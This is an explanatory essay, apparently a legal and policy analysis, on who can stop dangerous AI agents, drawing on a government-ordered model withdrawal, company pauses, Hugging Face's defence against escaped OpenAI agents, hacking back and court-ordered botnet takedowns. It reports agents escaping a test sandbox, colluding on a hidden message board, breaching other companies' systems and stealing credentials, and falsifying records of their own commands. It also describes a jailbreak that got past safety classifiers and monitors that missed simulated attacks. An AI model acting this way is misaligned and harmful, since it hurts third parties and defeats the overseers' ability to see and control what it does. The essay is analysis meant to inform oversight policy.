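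On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, which was for the general public, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and is one of its cloud suppliers, told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's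 Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who warned of civil and criminal penalties. The letter required the company to get government approval before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models worldwide.

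The order stopped access to two models, and neither side claimed that a particular agent had misbehaved. Every agent that relied on those models lost access, whether or not it was doing harm. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an operator could switch a harmful agent to one of them. The episode is therefore good evidence of how officials use a power over developers, but it provides little evidence of whether they could stop one dangerous agent.

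Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release anything, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

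David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source who summarised Anthropic's first position as "this is not a real issue", though a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Under Secretary Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported.

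On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic repeated this test on eight other models, and all of them could do it, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in disproving the claim, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could repeat them.

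### Misuse or haste

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He explains that export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by letter. The rules fit a model's weights best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. The rules arguably cover dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. It is much less clear whether they cover all remote use of a model. A ban that broad would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

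Rozenshtein mainly criticises the letter for applying no standard. He wants Congress to decide whether advanced models should need licences and, if so, to write meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic had the best reason of any company to demand sole control of its models, but it asked for much the same as Rozenshtein. In its statement of 12 June, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

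A grudge may have motivated the order. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. One source told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Other facts suggest a sincere security concern. The warning came from an investor with billions to lose, an official said no other model reached Mythos's level, and the controls ended after 18 days. Because the government withheld its finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the letter came from an honest official with good evidence or a vindictive one with none.

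The threat also affected other companies. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although an executive order of 2 June explicitly did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. A person familiar with the Anthropic order called it a "de-facto licensing regime".

Lieu and Thierer draw opposite lessons from the episode. Lieu thinks it shows what happens when officials have no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would fill some of these gaps, but a vindictive official could still exploit its broad triggers. The June order is a strong argument against secret and unreviewed orders, but it does not show that companies would decide better, since that depends on how they behave when stopping is expensive.

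### Whether companies stop their own systems

Anthropic was preparing to go public when, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, it refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company believed the risk was minor, and its later tests support that, though the timing looks bad. In April it had kept Mythos from the general public, giving up sales, because it considered the model too dangerous. Both decisions followed its own assessment of the risk, but they don't show what it would do if stopping meant falling behind a rival.

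In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Having a close rival does not make a developer's agents any safer for the strangers they might harm, though the developer might reasonably think that its own pause would achieve little if a less careful rival carried on. The change also counts against Thierer's hope that competition will raise standards, since competition led Anthropic to lower one.

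Last summer's pauses are better evidence for the companies. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

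In September, after an agent in training got past a network restriction, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Shelving a finished model is expensive and no order required it, so the decision is strong evidence that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue.

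Even so, most of these measures interrupted training and testing. The reports do not describe either company withdrawing a product from paying customers on its own initiative. That would be a harder decision, because customers complain and may leave. The companies also acted after their agents had entered other people's systems, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

OpenAI wants to automate some of these decisions. In a letter of 2 September to 31 members of Congress, which Goryachev quotes, it gave its "end goal" as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Making a pause the default is sensible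 because a manager who wants the work to continue has to justify it. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it has not published how long it takes to stop an agent after the first alert, and it still chooses what counts as severe.

An automatic shutdown also depends on detecting the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, and Axios reports that it missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells operators a simpler control, an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The switch doesn't give an operator a reason to stop its own agent while the agent is making money.

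Some company leaders now say they cannot slow down alone. The News International reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to limit their advances and work together on safety standards, even if they need an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Demis Hassabis agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), while Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed collective action. If competitors need the government's permission to stop together, they no longer fully control the decision.

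On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies gave up little by signing, so the Accord is weaker evidence of their willingness to stop a profitable system than OpenAI's shelved release is. If an auditor told a board that a product was unsafe to keep running and the board disagreed, a voluntary agreement would give the auditor no power to switch it off.

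## The view that affected parties and hosts may act for themselves

When Hugging Face stopped the intrusion of July 2026, it did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped from a hacking test onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The company connected that activity with Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

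Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

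Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company closed the flaws the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. It needed nobody's permission for the repairs. It still did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether that model ran on a developer's servers or the attacker's own.

This was self-help, which is action by a private party to protect itself without first going to a court or regulator. The strongest argument for it is that the party best able to stop an agent may not do so in time. On 27 June, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were misusing an internal software store. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed it, and resumed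 its hacking tests two days later.

But Hugging Face could protect only itself. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. It is also unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the attack. OpenAI (2026) credited its "security team and agents" with stopping the activity, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish.

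### What would justify acting alone

A right to act for oneself could cover refusing to allow an agent on one's own system, cutting off a customer under a contract, or accessing someone else's machine to stop an agent there. The law of self-defence usually lets a person harm someone else's interests only when the danger is imminent, leaving no time to call the authorities. The action must also be necessary, meaning that a milder one would not work, and the harm it does must be proportionate to the harm it prevents.

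Self-defense can be justified even when the attacker is not at fault. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. In *Self-Defense* (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that people may defend themselves even against someone who threatens them through no fault of his own, such as a man falling on them from a height. If so, it is easier to accept that they may defend themselves against a program. Whether the defense is proportionate still depends partly on the loss to people who rely on the program.

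### Refusing an agent on one's own system

Hugging Face's repairs meet all three conditions. The agents were already inside its systems, closing the flaws was about the mildest measure that would keep them out, and OpenAI lost nothing it had a right to.

The owner of a website can usually block an agent even when there is no emergency. The airline in the earlier example may refuse the fare-comparison agent's traffic simply because it would rather sell its tickets directly. Its right to do so comes from owning the servers and depends little on self-defence. The law becomes more complicated when a block fails and the owner asks a court to enforce it.

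Bidder's Edge, a company that compared prices across auction sites, sent eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. eBay blocked 169 of its internet addresses, but Bidder's Edge carried on through others. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered the company to stop. The requests made up less than 2% of eBay's total, but he reasoned that eBay's system could become unusable if other companies were free to do the same. He relied on trespass to chattels, the old tort of interfering with another person's movable property.

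California's Supreme Court limited that tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees, and had got around Intel's attempts to block them. The court held by four votes to three that Intel had no claim, because the emails had neither damaged nor threatened to impair its computers. But it also quoted a standard statement of the common law that an owner may use "reasonable force to protect his possession against even harmless interference". Intel could therefore keep filtering the emails, even though it could not get a court order to stop Hamidi from sending them. The same probably applies to an agent that pesters a business without slowing its computers.

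Courts have sometimes stopped website owners from blocking automated programs. In 2017, LinkedIn blocked hiQ Labs, whose programs collected public profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. hiQ depended on the profiles, and a federal judge ordered LinkedIn to remove the blocks while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2019, and again in 2022). It thought that computer-crime law probably does not protect pages that anyone can read without a password, and that LinkedIn might have wrongly interfered with hiQ's contracts with its customers. Later in 2022, after the order had been in force for about five years, the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

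### Amazon and the shopping agents

The current dispute concerns agents that log in with a customer's password. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents could not enter the store. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself as an AI agent, a step that would have let Amazon block it.

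Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime statute, and a similar California law. The federal statute makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. In March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, though she had called it a close question. She counted the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block Comet towards the $5,000, so Amazon's own attempts to block Comet helped it meet the threshold for suing. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), the injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

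The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the statute punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. The same court had earlier found Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith noted that the court had assumed in that case, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the statute applies to AI agents.

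Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended case but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Amazon can prove that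 Perplexity's own servers contact the store when the assistant runs on a phone, the reasoning that protected Perplexity in August may not apply there.

None of these rulings obliges Amazon to let an agent in. Mondaq advises retailers that they can still forbid agents in their terms of service, block them technically, and sue for breach of contract or in tort. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI system, from its store in September. In August, Amazon lost the use of the computer-crime statute against an agent that it could not reliably recognise. The licence plate that Zittrain proposes for agents would make them easier to refuse, but an agent that expects to be refused has a reason not to display it.

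The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court and welcomed the ruling, arguing that users operate the tool. That argument is persuasive about criminal law, because a shopper who asks a program to compare prices is not breaking into anything, and a retailer should not be able to make its customers' choice of software a crime. It is a weaker objection to blocking, because Amazon could also refuse to serve a shopper's human assistant. Amazon has its own shopping agents to promote, so it is not a neutral judge, and it faced no emergency that would count as self-defence. Its right to refuse therefore has to rest on ownership and contract, and competition law may limit both.

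### Cutting off a customer

A host that suspends a customer's agent does more damage than a website that blocks it. If the airline blocks the fare-comparison agent, the agent can still search other airlines, but travellers lose the whole service if the airline persuades the agent's cloud host to suspend it.

A host's legal authority comes mainly from its contract with the customer. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, has long had terms that let it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party. A host with such a term may therefore act to protect third parties as well as itself. Courts have generally enforced these contracts. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services suspended Parler, a social network, because it had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler asked a federal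 court to restore its service, but the judge refused, mainly because the contract allowed immediate suspension for breaking the rules on acceptable use. Parler was offline for about a month.

A contract can give a host the power to suspend a customer on little evidence, so the three conditions of self-defence are a better guide to when it should. In the July attack, the agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account on another company's storage service. OpenAI's report calls this company Organization 1. The account belonged to an ordinary user whose credential was already exposed on the internet. Suspending it on 12 July would have met all three conditions because the attack was under way, the company could not rely on a distant operator to stop it, and the user would have lost access to only one account for a few days.

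Deleting the account would have been a serious mistake. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from it, including two that Hugging Face had already cancelled during its own response. The match helped the companies realise they were investigating the same attack. A host should therefore freeze a suspect account and keep its contents, which also lets the customer recover everything if the suspicion is wrong.

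Hosts are most likely to overreach when the danger is not imminent and a complaint leaves time to ask the agent's operator for an explanation. A host can also constrain an agent instead of halting it, for example by blocking its traffic to the complaining company while the rest of its work continues. (Frequent unexplained suspensions would give operators a reason to run their agents on their own machines, where no host can intervene.)

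### Reaching into someone else's machine

If an agent keeps attacking from a computer that its victim does not control, the victim may want to break into that computer and stop it. Security specialists call this hacking back. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, has long argued for giving companies more freedom to do it, because police investigate few intrusions and victims have the most reason to pursue them.

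US law almost certainly forbids private parties from breaking into or damaging someone else's computer to stop an agent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access and intentional damage to another person's computer. It exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not private self-defence. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, has suggested that courts could read the traditional defence of property into the statute, but this argument is untested and anyone who relied on it would risk prison. Justice Department guidance warns victims that entering or damaging another system is probably illegal, whatever the motive.

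A defender could try to rely on necessity, which sometimes permits damaging the property of a person who poses no threat. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the crew had acted properly, but that the ship's owner must pay for the damage. By analogy, a hospital might be justified in shutting down a stranger's hijacked computer if that were the only way to keep its intensive care unit running, but it would owe the stranger compensation.

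That situation will be rare. Hugging Face could end the intrusion by fixing its own flaws and cancelling its credentials, so it did not need to enter the attacker's computer. A flood of traffic is harder for a victim to handle alone, because the victim's connection may fail before its filters can help, but an upstream internet provider can usually discard the traffic.

The most serious objection is that the victim may attack the wrong machine. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues in *Virtual Crime, Virtual Deterrence* (2005) that intruders route their attacks through other people's computers, so a right to strike back would often harm innocent people. An intruder could even frame a third party so that the victim attacks it.

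The July intrusion could have led to this mistake. The agents launched much of their attack from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The customer had left it open to the internet without a password, and an agent took control of the container it ran in. The agents also used short-lived tunnels, public text-sharing sites, and a web page screenshot service. If Hugging Face had traced the attack to its apparent source and struck back, it would have hit Modal's customer. OpenAI's agents would have lost one relay and could have looked for another.

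Blocking at one's own boundary avoids most of this problem, because the defender needs to know only what the traffic is doing. A program that is copying stolen credentials out of a server has no legitimate reason to be there, whoever sent it. Hugging Face showed that this works on a large scale when it reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and removed the intruder before it could say who the intruder was.

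Boundary blocks can still hurt people who did nothing wrong. On 10 July, one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. To shut out the agents, Hugging Face had to cancel credentials that belonged to real customers. But these customers could replace a credential in minutes and complain to a company they already knew, while the owner of a wrecked server might never find out who had wrecked it.

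Congress has considered legalising a limited form of hacking back. Tom Graves, a Republican from Georgia, and Kyrsten Sinema, then a Democratic representative from Arizona, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017. Graves introduced it again in 2019, but neither bill got out of committee. The bills would have given a victim of a persistent intrusion a defence against prosecution for entering the attacker's computer to identify or monitor the attacker or to disrupt the continuing attack. The victim would first have had to notify the FBI and receive an acknowledgement, and could not have destroyed other people's data, endangered public safety or intruded deeply into an intermediary, a computer that the attacker was using but did not own. Victims would still have been open to civil lawsuits, so a victim that damaged a stranger's computer might have had to pay for it.

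These limits address the problem of mistaken attribution, but they make the power much less useful. The container on Modal was an intermediary, so Hugging Face could have done little more there than look around. The attacker's own computers were inside OpenAI, and Hugging Face had not yet identified OpenAI as the source. A victim that knew this would have done better to call OpenAI, which could end the agents' runs and had good reason to do so.

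### Getting a court order first

Microsoft and the FBI have faced far less legal risk in disrupting botnets, which are networks of other people's computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The owner of an infected computer usually does not know about the infection, just as Modal's customer did not know about the agents.

In February 2010, Microsoft went to a federal court in Virginia over Waledac, a botnet that it believed could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. Microsoft did not know who ran the network, so it sued 27 unnamed people, but it knew which internet domains the infected computers contacted for instructions. The judge issued a temporary order without hearing from the defendants, who could have moved the network if warned, and the company that ran the .com registry disabled 277 domains. Microsoft then tried to notify the owners so they could contest the order.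 The operators did not appear, and the court later transferred the domains to Microsoft. The computers remained infected but had lost contact with their controllers.

The Justice Department and the FBI went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, which had infected more than two million computers and recorded banking passwords. With orders from a federal court in Connecticut, they seized five control servers and 29 domain names. The court also allowed a non-profit organisation, the Internet Systems Consortium, to run a substitute server. When an infected computer in the United States asked it for instructions, the server replied with a command that made Coreflood stop. The program started again whenever its owner restarted the computer, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Within about ten days, signals from infected American computers had fallen by roughly 90%. (The FBI asked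 owners for written consent before removing the program itself, which is a larger intrusion.)

In both cases, private parties supplied the technical knowledge and acted under a court's authority. Neither operation depended on knowing who the criminals were, because the order targeted the places from which they controlled the network. An affected party could likewise ask a court to order an AI agent's host to suspend it, or its model supplier to refuse its requests. The order would reach only companies within the court's jurisdiction, so stopping agents on foreign servers would require a different solution.

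A court that hears only one side can also make a serious mistake. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a federal judge in Nevada to give it control of 23 domains that belonged to No-IP, a small company whose service criminals were using to reach infected computers. Microsoft intended to filter out the harmful traffic and let the rest through, but its systems failed, and No-IP said that millions of its customers' addresses stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later acknowledged that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. Microsoft might have avoided both the seizure and the outage by calling No-IP first.

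Courts also act slowly compared with an agent. The attack on Hugging Face took about three days, mostly over a weekend. The company could not sensibly have waited for its lawyers to prepare a case before fixing its security flaws. A court order is most useful when victims can keep an agent out but cannot halt it themselves, especially if it moves on to new targets.

### Automated defenders

Hugging Face's defence was itself partly automated. An AI system that sorts security alerts connected the signals that revealed the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed the attack. The company says the agents did in hours what would usually take days.

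An automated defender should have no greater rights than the person who runs it. The Iowa Supreme Court applied a similar principle to a simpler device in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). A couple had set a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles. The court upheld his award of damages because owners may not use a device to inflict an injury they would have no right to inflict in person. The gun would have fired at any visitor, even one who was harmless or would have left at a shout.

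An AI agent can judge such things much better than a shotgun can, but an attacker can exploit its judgement. Hugging Face's analysts had to separate real damage from decoy activity. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to falsify the record of their own commands, and had done so in parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. If an attacker tricks a defensive agent into blocking a hospital's address, the owner loses contact with the hospital until somebody corrects the error. If the defensive agent can also break into other computers, the attacker can use it to attack the hospital.

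This difference supports giving automated defenders wide freedom to refuse traffic and cancel credentials on their owner's system, where delay is dangerous and the owner can undo most mistakes. A host could let an automated defender freeze an account for an hour, but an employee should decide whether the suspension continues. The case for letting an automated defender enter a stranger's machine is weaker than the case for letting a person do so, because two defenders that misclassify each other as attackers could do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

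Automation also gives developers some control over who can defend themselves. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, and recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before an emergency. The commercial models' safeguards may well have prevented other attacks, but in this case they constrained only the victim. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. A hospital or small business that has never dealt with OpenAI would need to arrange such access before an attack, since it could not wait for approval during one.

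## The view that the power should be divided

In July, Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI could end it, but it took them days to find each other. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, expects this to be common with AI agents. He argues that nobody can halt such an agent alone. The party with legal authority may lack the technical means, the party that first recognises the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from the agent has little reason to stop it. He would therefore leave the power with several parties, require each to be able to use its share, and have the law coordinate them.

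### Escalators, refineries and railways

He argues that any arrangement for stopping a dangerous machine must specify what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

The answers are easy for an escalator, because anyone is allowed to press the emergency button and people need no training to see the danger, but they still might not press it. On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then publicised its emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. But a sudden stop can also injure riders,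 and Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters.

A refinery has to be shut down in sequence, so it can't let every worker stop it directly. US federal law leaves emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. Other workers may refuse a task that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but they can't stop the plant. California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Its refineries must now authorize every employee to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard, and authorize the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. This gives every employee a formal say but leaves the decision to someone who knows how to shut the unit down safely. Experts still make mistakes, as at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, where operators blamed a series of alarms on a familiar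 fault and a toxic gas release killed four workers.

On railways, stopping one train also endangers the train behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required everyone likely to be near an obstruction, from drivers to gatekeepers, to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop, and had to treat silence afterwards as a sign of danger. Passengers today have less power. Their alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so that people can get out. At Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track after seeing no response.

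With an AI agent, all these difficulties can arise together, and the agent may also try to get around the stop. If several parties each stop the part they control, they can make matters worse. In July 2013, a parked train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which the lead locomotive's engine kept pressurised. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A cloud host that suspends the trading assistant between two linked trades makes a similar mistake on a much smaller scale, because it stops one part without accounting for what depends on it.

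### What Perez would require

Somebody can halt an agent at the model, the servers or the connections to outside services, and Perez adds two more sites, the processors and the power supply. He notes that the July attack revealed another, the shared software store through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. The law should require whoever controls a site to be able to stop the agent there, and to do so when ordered. That party need not have the authority to decide when to stop it. For example, a regulator could order a cloud firm to use a switch that the law requires the firm to maintain.

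The switch at the processors could be an authorisation that the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew at intervals. Without renewal, the agent would stop. Perez considers this a partial answer because it depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. A missed renewal could also halt a hospital's agents along with an attacker's.

He wants an interruption plan in place before an agent is deployed, binding everyone whose cooperation a stop would require, so that they don't work against each other. He points to the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to contain it together, and one participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, "because they'd quit". A binding plan could require the broker to cancel the trading assistant's open orders before the host suspends its server.

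Perez proposes an emergency power over infrastructure. The agency that oversees an AI system could order compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools to interrupt specified activity, but only when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and state what must happen before the agent can resume and who may certify that it has happened. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed afresh that it was necessary, and affected parties could seek prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders. Limits on each order matter more in Perez's version than in the Act because it would let officials act before an incident and would reach more companies.

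**Access to evidence.** A model's developer usually knows the most about it and has a strong interest in keeping it running. Perez proposes three changes to the EU's AI Act to give more weight to what operators know. Operators would receive the documents describing how the provider tested the system. They would report serious incidents to the public authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the Act now requires them to inform the provider first. If an operator had credible evidence that a condition for stopping might have been met, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period.

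Independent evaluators would also gain enforceable rights to inspect models, test procedures and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough), to contest the findings, and to get answers from the authority. Amodei proposed in September that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do so, but the arrangement is voluntary.

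Some stops will fail, so Perez also proposes ways to limit the damage. Physical equipment run by an agent would need a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. His example is a connected oven that overheats while a child is alone in the kitchen. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. The supervising authority would need its own fallback plan in case it depends on the system it wants to stop.

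For certain actions, the law could require a delay between the agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a storage firm might keep deleted files recoverable for a time. Perez would limit these delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records, and individuals would be entitled to copies of their critical medical and financial records, stored where the agent cannot reach them.

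These proposals would help operators and evaluators a lot, but bystanders less. The operator's right to a reasoned decision resembles the California worker's right to recommend a shutdown, because both require someone with more power to listen. Hugging Face neither operated nor evaluated OpenAI's agents. Perez criticises existing AI laws for ignoring what bystanders know, but apart from the manual control, his own reforms give affected parties no comparable right to initiate a stop. Requiring a reasoned decision on credible reports from victims as well would close the gap, but it would also lead to more false complaints.

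### The unilateralist's curse

When several parties can each halt an agent, the most easily alarmed one effectively decides. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group of well-meaning people who can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The step happens if even one person overestimates its value by enough. The group will therefore take harmful steps more often than a typical member would alone, and more often as the group grows.

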